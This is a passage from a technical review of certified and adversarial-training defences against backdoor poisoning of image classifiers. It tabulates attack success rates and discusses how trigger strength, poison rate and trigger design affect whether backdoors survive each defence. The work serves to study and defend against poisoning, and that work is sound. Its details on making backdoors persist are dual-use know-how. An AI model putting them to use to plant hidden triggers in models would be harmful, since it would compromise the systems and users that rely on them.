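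One might expect the certificate for "bird" to be the weaker one. A triggered truck still looks almost exactly like a truck, so a little noise might tip it back into its original class. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested this intuition and found the opposite. They measured how much the labels of noisy copies vary, using the entropy

W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of copies assigned to class k. W is 0 if every copy gets the same label, about 0.33 if the copies split 90 to 10 between two classes, and about 2.3 if they split evenly among ten. Grosse and colleagues used 250 noisy copies per image, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Images with a working trigger had lower W than clean images, especially when the noise was weak. A pattern that the network had not been trained on had no such effect. Backdoors that succeeded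 more often also had lower W, with a correlation of −0.77 on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST.

The difference was large enough for a statistical test to separate working triggers from unlearned patterns almost perfectly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. But it compared a batch of clean images with a batch of triggered ones, and a defender rarely has a batch of triggered images. The researchers also stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks at about 60% clean accuracy, which may have made predictions on clean images unusually unstable and exaggerated the difference.

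Stable predictions do not prove that anyone planted a backdoor either. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction method, to search for patterns that make a network assign every image to one class. They found such patterns even in networks trained only on clean data, and these patterns made predictions as stable as real triggers did.

In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test by smoothing backdoored networks and checking whether the triggers still worked. Their own attack, DFST, uses a generative network to make each image look as if it was taken at sunset, so the changed pixels differ from image to image. The attacker then repeatedly retrains the classifier so that it stops relying on simple cues such as a purple tint. Cheng and colleagues compared DFST with a patch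 and a plain colour filter on networks that classify German traffic signs.

| Noise σ | DFST: clean accuracy (%) | DFST: attack success (%) | Patch: clean accuracy (%) | Patch: attack success (%) | Filter: clean accuracy (%) | Filter: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 | 80.6 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
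| 0.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 | 48.8 | 89.8 | 38.9 | 91.3 |

At the highest noise level, the network with the patch backdoor classified fewer than half of the clean signs correctly, but the patch still worked about 90% of the time. A denoising network placed before the classifier could recover some of the lost accuracy, though it might also restore parts of the trigger.

Some of these figures are odd. The scores of 100% are higher than the same networks' accuracy without noise, which was 96% to 98%, and the filter network did worse at σ = 0.05 than at σ = 0.1. A small number of test images may explain this. It would not explain the gaps of 20 to 50 points in the last row, but smaller differences in the table mean little.

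The certified radii from this test only partly agree with Grosse and colleagues' findings. At σ = 0.5, triggered images had a larger radius than clean ones for all three attacks (0.30 against 0.20 for DFST). At σ = 0.2, the order reversed (0.16 against 0.29). Triggered predictions are therefore not always more stable than clean ones, but the noise did not remove the backdoor in either case.

### Smoothing the training as well

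Theorists disagree about whether some other kind of smoothing could immunise a finished model against backdoors. The certificates for poisoned data start earlier, with the training set. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, relied on the fact that smoothing works for any function, whether its input is an image, a text or a network's weights. They treated training and prediction together as a single function:

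f(X, y, x) = the label that a classifier trained on images X with labels y gives to the test image x

A backdoor attack changes some entries of X, y and x, so it is simply a change to this function's input. The defence then has four steps:

1. Change each pixel and each label in the training set at random with a probability of 10%, and do the same to the pixels of the test image.
2. Train a classifier on the noisy training set and use it to classify the noisy test image.
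3. Repeat this 10,000 times with fresh noise and count the labels.
4. Return the most common label, and calculate from its share of the vote how many entries an attacker could change without altering the result.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a very small problem, telling handwritten 1s from 7s in pure black and white. They used 100 training images and a two-layer network. For 36% of the 1,000 test images, they proved that the smoothed label was correct and would stay the same if an attacker changed any two entries.

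The limit of two changes covers the training pixels, the training labels and the test image combined, which have 79,284 entries in total. The smallest dirty-label backdoor needs three changes: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. Only a clean-label attack with a single poisoned image and a one-pixel trigger fits within the limit.

The limit is so low because the proof must assume the worst case. If an attacker turns one black pixel white, the share of noisy copies in which that pixel is black falls from 90% to 10%. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it must cover the case where every classifier depended on that pixel. In that case, the leading label needs more than 94.4% of the vote to withstand one change, 99.4% to withstand two and 99.93% to withstand three. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 classifiers falls just short of establishing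 the last figure with 99.9% confidence. To certify more changes, a defender has to train more classifiers or add more noise, which makes the digits harder to learn. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

### Gaussian noise on the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, replaced the random flips with Gaussian noise on the training images. Their certificate limits the combined L2 size of all the changes to the training images. If δᵢ is the change to image i, the prediction is safe as long as

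√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r images, the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ / 2√r) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the right-hand side is Cohen and colleagues' radius divided by √r. Poisoning 100 images instead of one therefore reduces the largest certifiable trigger to a tenth of its size.

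The RAB certificate guarantees that a triggered test image gets the same label as it would if the training images had not contained the trigger. It places no limit on the trigger at test time, which matters for Chen and colleagues' blended trigger because that trigger can be stronger at test time than in the training data. But the hypothetical training set without triggers keeps the attacker's labels, so trucks relabelled as birds are still labelled as birds. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against label flipping.

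Networks trained on noisy images did badly on test images without noise, but adding fresh random noise to each test image would have weakened the bound. The researchers calculated a hash of each trained model's file, a number determined by the file's contents, and used it to generate one fixed noise pattern for that model's test images. Because the model determines the pattern, the proof can treat the pattern as part of the model. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

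The main results are much lower because they count only triggered images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinarily trained network. The ranges in the table cover three triggers: one pixel, four pixels and random noise blended over the whole image.

| Dataset | σ | Models trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, RAB (%) | Triggered images correct, RAB (%) | Triggered images certified correct, RAB (%) |
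|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6–41.2 | 23.1–24.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5 | 56.7–56.8 | 42.8–42.9 | 24.1–24.5 |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93.0–94.8 | 91.5–91.8 | 29.9–38.6 | 9.2–15.9 |

Activation clustering, which removes training images with unusual internal representations, sometimes did better than RAB, although it comes without a proof. It classified 57% to 64% of the triggered images correctly on MNIST and 45% to 54% on ImageNette, but only 27% to 31% on CIFAR-10, where RAB did better.

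All the triggers in these experiments had an L2 size of 0.1, which is very small. A trigger of this size could change a single grey pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round much of the trigger away.

A trigger this small also fits easily inside an ordinary certified radius, so a defender could rule out its effect at test time with one network trained on noisy images, rather than 1,000 networks. RAB adds protection against an attacker who strengthens the trigger at test time, but experiments with a single trigger size do not measure that benefit.

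The amount of computation needed also limits the certificate. Weber and colleagues reduced it by starting from pretrained networks and fine-tuning them on 0.1% of the training data, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. This probably explains the low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. If all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the limit on the combined size of the changes is then about 0.49, which covers a trigger of size 0.1 in up to 24 images. The checkerboard attack of Gao and colleagues changes about 500 images with a trigger of size up to 5.2, so its combined size can reach 116, over 200 times the limit. A full-strength checkerboard in a single image is about ten times the limit.

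Weber and colleagues avoided repeated training for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, because the smoothed vote can be calculated exactly. Certifying one input took 2.5 seconds. The method certified 33% to 42% of triggered inputs on a dataset that describes each email with 57 numbers, but less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where comparing raw pixels works poorly.

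### Training on small random samples

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, argue that the certificates from Wang and colleagues and from Weber and colleagues are too weak for practical use because images have so many dimensions. Every changed pixel in every poisoned image counts towards the limit on what a certificate can cover. BagFlip reduces this problem by training most of its models without most of the poisoned images.

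Each model trains on a "bag" of k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n examples in the training set. If r of the n examples are poisoned, the chance that a bag contains none of them is

(1 − r/n)ᵏ

With 100 poisoned images among 60,000 and bags of 100 images, about 85% of the bags are clean. Bagging alone leaves the trigger in the test image intact, so BagFlip also changes pixels and labels at random, as Wang and colleagues did. This noise affects both the test image and any poisoned examples in a bag.

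The certificate covers an attacker who alters up to r training examples, changing up to s features in each of them and in the test image. A flipped label counts as one of the s changes. A one-pixel dirty-label trigger in ten images therefore needs r = 10 and s = 2, whereas Wang and colleagues would count it as 21 separate changes. The guarantee is also more complete than RAB's, because the model trained on poisoned data must give the triggered image the same label that the model trained on clean data gives the clean image.

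To calculate r, Zhang and colleagues look for the worst learning algorithm that would still produce the observed vote. They compare how likely each random outcome (a bag plus a test image) is with clean data and with poisoned data. The worst algorithm gives the right answer on the outcomes that poisoning makes rarest. In their toy example there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
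|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the right label wins 95% of the vote with clean data. The worst-case algorithm is right on outcome 3 first, then on outcomes 1 and 2. These three outcomes make up 90% of the vote, and half of outcome 4 makes up the remaining 5%. With poisoned data, the same outcomes give the right label 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the vote. This is still a majority, so the prediction is certified.

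A real problem has exponentially many outcomes, too many to list. Zhang and colleagues group them by the number of poisoned examples in the bag and by how much closer the noisy data are to the clean version than to the poisoned one. The number of groups grows only in proportion to k²d, where d is the number of features, and the calculation takes time proportional to d³ + k²d². A looser version of the proof needs even less computation. The defender can also compute the certificate for every possible vote share in advance and reuse the trained models for every test input.

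BagFlip produced stronger certificates against backdoors than earlier methods in experiments on image classification and malware detection. Its certificates count the features an attacker changes, which suits malware particularly well. An attacker may add one line of code to harmless programs in the training data and later add the same line to malware, which changes few features but may change them completely. The certificates are much less suited to a blended trigger, which changes every pixel.

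### Adjusting the noise to each image

In *RAB*, every image receives noise of the same strength. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSB*, point out that this is ideal only if every image is equally far from the boundary between two classes. They measured these distances and found wide variation. Strong noise can push an image near the boundary into the wrong class, while an image far from it could tolerate more noise and gain a larger certified radius.

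Cert-SSB therefore searches for the best noise level, σ, for each image. It adjusts σ in small steps in the direction that increases the certified radius. It then adds noise at the chosen levels to the training images, trains several models and combines their votes.

Letting the noise level depend on the image breaks the usual proof, which compares an image with an altered version of it under the same noise. The altered version may get a different noise level and so, in effect, a different classifier. Qiao and colleagues deal with this by storing the certified region around each image and adjusting the regions so that they do not overlap. An image's certificate can then depend on which other images the defender has already processed.

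They report better certification than earlier methods on several benchmark datasets. The improvement comes from using the noise more efficiently. The certificate still covers only triggers below a certain size.

### A certificate built on differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much the result of a random procedure M can depend on any one record. For any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set B of possible results,

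P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The same inequality limits poisoning, because if no single record can change the trained model much, no single poisoned record can either.

Weber and colleagues had already tried RAB with networks trained under differential privacy and saw no significant improvement in certified accuracy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the theory of differential privacy to combine separate guarantees. It describes each random step by a curve that gives the smallest valid δ at each ε. Existing software for privacy calculations can combine these curves numerically, even when one step is a complicated training procedure and another is simple noise on the test image. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who both poisons the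 training data and alters the test image. The paper notes that RAB and Cert-SSB do not cover this combination, because they do not establish whether the trigger would change the label even without poisoning.

One version of the method divides the training data into N parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote on noisy copies of the test image. A poisoned example can affect only one part. Suppose the attacker makes R changes to the training set and adds a trigger of L2 size τ at test time. In the worst case, the right label's share of the vote falls from p to

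(1 − R/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − τ/σ )

and the prediction is safe if this is still above one half. With 100 parts, p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the largest trigger the defender can certify is 0.33 without poisoning, 0.29 with 10 changes to the training set and 0.08 with 40. At 45 changes it reaches zero.

The other version uses DP-SGD, a standard private training method. At each step, it picks a small random batch of examples, limits how strongly each one can influence the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Over eight passes through CIFAR-10 with the paper's settings, the condition for a safe prediction is approximately

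(0.048R)² + (τ/σ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

If the right label has 99% of the vote, the defender can certify the prediction against about 48 changes to the training set when there is no test-time trigger, or about 44 when there is also a trigger of size τ = σ. Each change adds or removes one example, so replacing an image counts as two.

An added example can contain any trigger and any label, whereas RAB covers only faint triggers in the training data and does not cover wrong labels. The limit on the trigger's size now applies to the test image. In one MNIST experiment, the certificate allowed a change of 0.2, while turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.

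The method still takes a lot of computation because the defender has to train many DP-SGD models to estimate the vote, and certifying R changes requires checking R + 1 combinations of additions and removals. Private training also tends to lower accuracy. The paper's experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10 and start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the proof holds only if this network is clean.

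At these settings, the certificates cover at most a few dozen changes to the training set and test-time triggers with an L2 size of a few tenths. The checkerboard attack poisons 500 images and far exceeds both limits. Splitting the training set into more parts would extend the certificate to more poisoned examples, but each model would have fewer images to learn from. With 1,001 parts, the minimum needed to outvote 500 corrupted models, each model would train on about 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

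## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training provides no certificate, but it requires training only one network instead of hundreds. The developer trains on the worst-case version of every image and then measures whether the backdoor formed. In two experiments with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, the result depended on which image changes were used in training. Training against small changes in pixel values made the backdoor stronger, while training against changes that moved pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%.

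### A defence that strengthened the backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, used a clean-label attack that placed a patch in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images. The patch measured 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21×21 on the larger ImageNet images. They left out the step in which Turner and colleagues make the poisoned images hard to classify, because it might have interfered with adversarial training. They trained one network normally and another against worst-case L∞ changes of up to 0.3 (MNIST) or 8/255 (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

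| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on adversarial examples (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network learns. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on stronger, more visible features instead, such as a patch.

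The sizes of the changes support this explanation. With a limit of 8/255, the worst-case search can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.03 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.97, so a black-and-white patch keeps 94% of its contrast. Even at the MNIST limit of 0.3, it keeps 40%. Adversarial training therefore removes many of the natural cues that compete with a clean-label patch but leaves the patch almost unchanged.

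As further evidence, the researchers compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a prediction. For one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture, the adversarially trained network's maps were closer than the ordinary network's to what a person would look at. This is consistent with the explanation, but a few maps can't show that the change in features caused the rise in attack success.

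Another of their triggers fits this explanation less easily. It sets the blue values in a small region to zero, which a person barely notices, and Weng and colleagues class it as a non-robust feature. Adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The explanation still holds if a "strong" feature is one that involves large changes in pixel values, whether or not people can see them. Removing the blue from a pixel can change one value by as much as 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255.

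Adversarial training also let the attacker use smaller triggers and less poison. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%, and that of the 3×3 patch with only 1% poison from 15.2% to 88.9%. Interval bound propagation, a training method that provides provable robustness by tracking the range of values each neuron can take, also raised attack success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%. Its proof covers only small changes to the input, so it does not cover the patch.

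The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, where reviewers thought the word "trade-off" was misleading. They thought the experiments showed that robust models rely on different features, which tend to include clean-label triggers. Some of the paper's results support this view. On CIFAR-10, adding denoising layers without adversarial training raised the attack success rate to 99.6%, while accuracy on adversarial examples stayed at 0%. On MNIST, combining the same layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy on adversarial examples and an attack success rate of 20.8%, close to the 17.2% for an undefended network. Adversarial robustness and vulnerability to backdoors therefore need not increase together.

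### Effects on other backdoor defences

A developer could try to combine adversarial training with a method that first removes poisoned images. Weng and colleagues tried two such methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Spectral signatures removes images whose internal activations are far from the average for their class. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 5% clean-label poison, 50.1% of the images it removed were poisoned.

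Random selection would have done as well as this method. At a 5% poison rate, 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, which is half of the 5,000 images in the target class, so random selection from that class would have a hit rate of 50%. At poison rates of 1% and 0.5%, the method's hit rates were 10.6% and 5.2%, and random selection would have given 10% and 5%. Weng and colleagues report that after the filtering, the attack still succeeded 97.1% of the time with spectral signatures and 97.5% with activation clustering.

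Neural Cleanse, the trigger reconstruction method that Grosse and colleagues used, seemed to benefit from adversarial training. Here the defender uses it to repair the network by reconstructing a likely trigger, adding it to images of every class, and fine-tuning the network on them, so that the trigger no longer predicts any label. With a complicated trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. A likely reason is that faint noise doesn't change a robust network's prediction, so the search has to find something closer to the real trigger.

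These comparisons changed both the training method and the type of poison. The ordinary networks had dirty-label poison, while the adversarially trained ones had clean-label poison. Clean-label images are harder to detect in any network, so adversarial training may not have caused the filters to fail. The same problem affects the encouraging result for Neural Cleanse.

### Letting the pixels move

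Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with several perturbation sets and a range of sizes. They first poisoned 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a clean-label 3×3 checkerboard. As they raised the L∞ limit towards 12/255, adversarial training made the backdoor stronger, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 12/255, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

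The drop at 16/255 is hard to explain, because a full-strength patch is still 16 times larger than the limit. It is also not dependable. Weng and colleagues found 100% attack success at the same limit, with clean accuracy of 62.8%, but they poisoned ten times as many images and used a different network.

Spatial adversarial training worked much better. The worst-case search may move each pixel slightly, and each pixel in the new image is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by 0.4 pixels makes each new pixel 60% of one square and 40% of the next. Black (0) and white (1) become 0.4 and 0.6, so the pattern loses 80% of its contrast. An L∞ change of 8/255 could remove only 6%. Gao and colleagues used a spatial budget of 0.025, which allows a shift of about this size if positions run from −1 to 1 across the image, as they do in common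 software.

The search can also disrupt the trigger. For a stamped image labelled "bird", it looks for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in "bird". If the network has begun to rely on the checkerboard, scrambling the checkerboard is an effective way to reduce that confidence. The network must then learn to predict the label from something else.

Random changes take less computation than worst-case ones because they need no search, so Gao and colleagues compared the two. They made the same comparison for a cartoon blended over the whole image, this time changing pixel values instead of positions.

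| Trigger | Changes during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | None | 94.8 | 100 |
| 3×3 patch | Worst-case movement, 0.025 | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| 3×3 patch | Random movement, σ = 0.1 | 83.7 | 45.0 |
| 3×3 patch | Random movement, σ = 0.15 | 80.5 | 9.9 |
| Blended cartoon | None | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Blended cartoon | Worst-case L∞ change, 4/255 | 87.2 | 4.6 |
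| Blended cartoon | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.9 | 56.9 |
| Blended cartoon | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 79.4 | 12.5 |

At about the same clean accuracy, the backdoor was more than ten times as likely to work after training with random perturbations as after training with worst-case ones. Random noise, which randomised smoothing also uses, rarely aligns with the trigger, whereas the search for worst-case perturbations is guided by what the network has learned.

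Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found direct evidence that the search for adversarial examples tends to produce changes resembling the trigger. They made adversarial examples from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without aiming for any particular wrong label. A clean network spread them about evenly over the classes, but a backdoored one put most of them in the attacker's target class. Inside the backdoored network, these images also produced features similar to those of triggered images. Niu and colleagues use this to repair trained models, but it also matters during adversarial training, because when the search adds something like the trigger to a clean image of a truck, the network has to learn to still classify it as a truck.

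### Matching the training to the trigger

These results suggest that adversarial training stops a backdoor when the changes it covers resemble the trigger or can destroy it. If so, L∞ training should work better than spatial training against whole-image triggers, the reverse of the result for patches. In fact, L∞ training at 4/255 almost eliminated the blended backdoor, while spatial training failed even with a budget of 0.1, four times what was enough for the patch. Moving the pixels of a large cartoon by a fraction of a pixel's width leaves it easy to recognise.

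The perturbation set does not have to contain the whole trigger. A blend with a = 0.1 can change a pixel value by up to 0.1, over six times the limit of 4/255, but most values change by much less. Blending random noise into a mid-grey image typically changes a value by about 0.03, roughly twice the limit. The search can therefore remove a large part of the blend from a poisoned image but almost none of a black-and-white patch.

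In the journal version of their study, Gao and colleagues also varied the blend strength a. L∞ adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 almost stopped the blended attack up to a = 0.15 and greatly weakened it at a = 0.2. Defending against a trigger made of smooth waves required a higher limit, 12/255, which left clean accuracy at about 78%. Spatial adversarial training did not stop this trigger, presumably because a smooth wave looks almost the same after a small shift.

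Adversarial training easily stopped WaNet, the warping attack, with every perturbation set tested. Spatial training resembles the warp most closely, but L∞ training can also counteract it because the warp changes pixel values only slightly. The WaNet result is therefore consistent with the principle but is a weak test of it.

The defense's success also depends on the amount and type of poison. Against dirty-label patches, spatial training needed a larger budget of 0.075, and even that was not enough when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues also tried CutMix, the augmentation that Borgnia and colleagues recommend, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Both weakened clean-label patches but did poorly against dirty-label ones.

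In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) independently checked the L∞ results on three datasets. They poisoned 10% of the training images, except for the label-consistent attack, which needed more, and then trained against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The first three columns of the table show attack success after this training, and the last shows the result of their own method, described below.

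| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 with filtering first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 1.3 |
| Trojan (patch) | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 1.4 |
| Label-consistent (patch) | 100 | 69.6 | 97.7 | 0.6 |
| InputAware (stripes that vary by image) | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 6.9 |
| Blended (whole image) | 3.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| SSBA (whole image, varies by image) | 7.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
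| WaNet (warp) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

L∞ adversarial training works against almost all whole-image triggers, such as blends and warps, but fails against almost all local ones, such as patches. This confirms the failure that Weng and colleagues found and shows how much it depends on the trigger. A developer who tested only one type of trigger would therefore conclude that the training is either useless against backdoors or nearly a complete defense.

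### Defending against an unknown trigger

A developer doesn't know which kind of trigger the data might contain, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of change in composite adversarial training. For each training image, the search first moves the pixels and then changes their values, with small budgets of 0.025 for movement and 2/255 for pixel values.

They compared it with four other defences. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons from a trained model, and neural attention distillation (NAD), which retrains the model with a second network as a guide, both need clean images. DP-SGD, the private training method, and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) do not. ABL uses the training loss to pick out likely poisoned images and then makes the network unlearn them. The table gives averages over seven attacks.

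| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 97.2 | 75.9 | 97.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2 | 79.0 | 60.3 | 43.9 |
| NAD | 88.2 | 7.8 | 61.8 | 20.8 |
| DP-SGD | 70.7 | 75.5 | 23.2 | 48.0 |
| ABL | 80.5 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 45.1 |
| Composite training | 81.6 | 2.4 | 56.2 | 5.5 |

Composite training was also more consistent than its competitors. On CIFAR-10, its highest attack success rate was 5.5%, while ABL's ranged from 0% to 98.8% depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time against composite training. Both the spatial and L∞ parts were necessary, because the blended attack still succeeded about 80% of the time with spatial training alone, and L∞ training alone did not stop the patch attack.

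NAD is the closest competitor to composite training, and it kept 6.6 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a developer with a small set of trusted images might reasonably prefer it. Composite training suits a developer who has no data they know to be clean. But when Gao and colleagues raised the share of patched images to 5% or 10%, it no longer removed the backdoor, though it still reduced attack success considerably.

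Zhao and Wressnegger avoid the second perturbation set by filtering the data. They noticed that after ordinary training, a small adversarial change easily flips the label of a clean image but not of an image with a patch. Grosse and colleagues had found the same stability in triggered images by adding random noise. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
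2. Search for an adversarial change of up to 2/255 on every training image, and set aside the images whose labels hold.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the rest, with a limit of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the filter kept 82% of the images and cut the poisoned share from 10% to 0.13%. It left the share at 10% for the blended attack, but the third step prevents that kind of backdoor. Average attack success fell to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of 82.9%, and to below 2% on the other two datasets. The combination works because the second step can detect triggers that resist the search in the third.

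A theory published in 2026 suggests that attackers could offset part of such a filter's effect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a fraction π of the data. For a simplified network that learns its own features, what matters is

π α⁴

where α is the trigger's strength. Reducing the poisoned share from 10% to 0.13% divides π by 77, and tripling α makes up for it, because 3⁴ = 81. This calculation applies to ordinary training, and a stronger trigger would also be easier for the filter to find. There may be a limit to what strength can achieve anyway. In another simplified model, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines, and experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

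In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) create simulated poisons during training and mix them into the batches to make the network less sensitive to real ones. This brings the training closer to the actual threat, but the defender still has to guess what the attacker's poison looks like. Gao and colleagues judged the method's performance unsatisfactory.

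Attackers can also design triggers to survive adversarial training. Gao and colleagues tested an attacker who searches for changes to the poisoned images that will plant a backdoor despite L∞ training. Attack success stayed below 3%. However, the same attack reached at most 48.7% against ordinary training, where a plain checkerboard reaches 100%, so its failure is weak evidence that L∞ training resists such attackers. A solid square several pixels wide might be a harder test for composite training, because moving it by half a pixel changes only its edges.

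*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a pattern that exploits features networks already use. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks much more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but did not reduce the backdoor's success rate. Training on perturbations of the same general kind as the trigger therefore does not always remove a backdoor.

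### Spare capacity and contradictory labels

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a backdoor is possible and when adversarial training must reveal it. They answer the first question with what they call memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling all ordinary inputs correctly.

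Suppose, for example, that a corner pixel is black in every ordinary MNIST image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on that corner has no effect on ordinary digits because the pixel's value is always 0. An attacker who lights up the pixel in some mislabelled training images can therefore make the weight as large as necessary without changing how the classifier labels any ordinary digit. More generally, if the inputs have d dimensions and the ordinary data use only s of them, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s.

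Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor in their sense is possible if this capacity is at least 1 for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is 0. The capacity of a linear classifier is 0 when ordinary data fill a solid region of the whole space, because any change to its weights would then mislabel some ordinary inputs. When a backdoor is possible, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the classifier's complexity and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction of a very large dataset can be tiny.

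Their second result explains how adversarial training can detect poison. It uses the robust error, the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed change:

L(h) = average over (x, y) of [ 1 if h(p(x)) ≠ y for some p in F, otherwise 0 ]

Here h is the classifier and F is the set of allowed changes, including no change. Suppose F includes adding the attacker's checkerboard. Then h is counted as correct on a clean truck image only if it outputs "truck" both with and without the checkerboard. A poisoned truck image already has the checkerboard and is labeled "bird", so h must output "bird" to be correct on it. No classifier can do both on similar trucks, so the robust error stays high when enough of the data is poisoned.

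If adversarial training reaches a low robust error, the classifier therefore resists the backdoor; otherwise, the developer knows that something is wrong with the data. The proof assumes that F contains the trigger, that no change in F alters an image's true class, and that the developer can find the classifier with the lowest robust error. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates that classifier.

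*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates these results, reports a test on MNIST with no poisoning and with four increasing levels of it. Robust error on the training set was 9% without poisoning and rose to 13%, 24%, 27% and 41% as the poisoning increased. At every poisoned level, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary training and at most 5% of the time with adversarial training.

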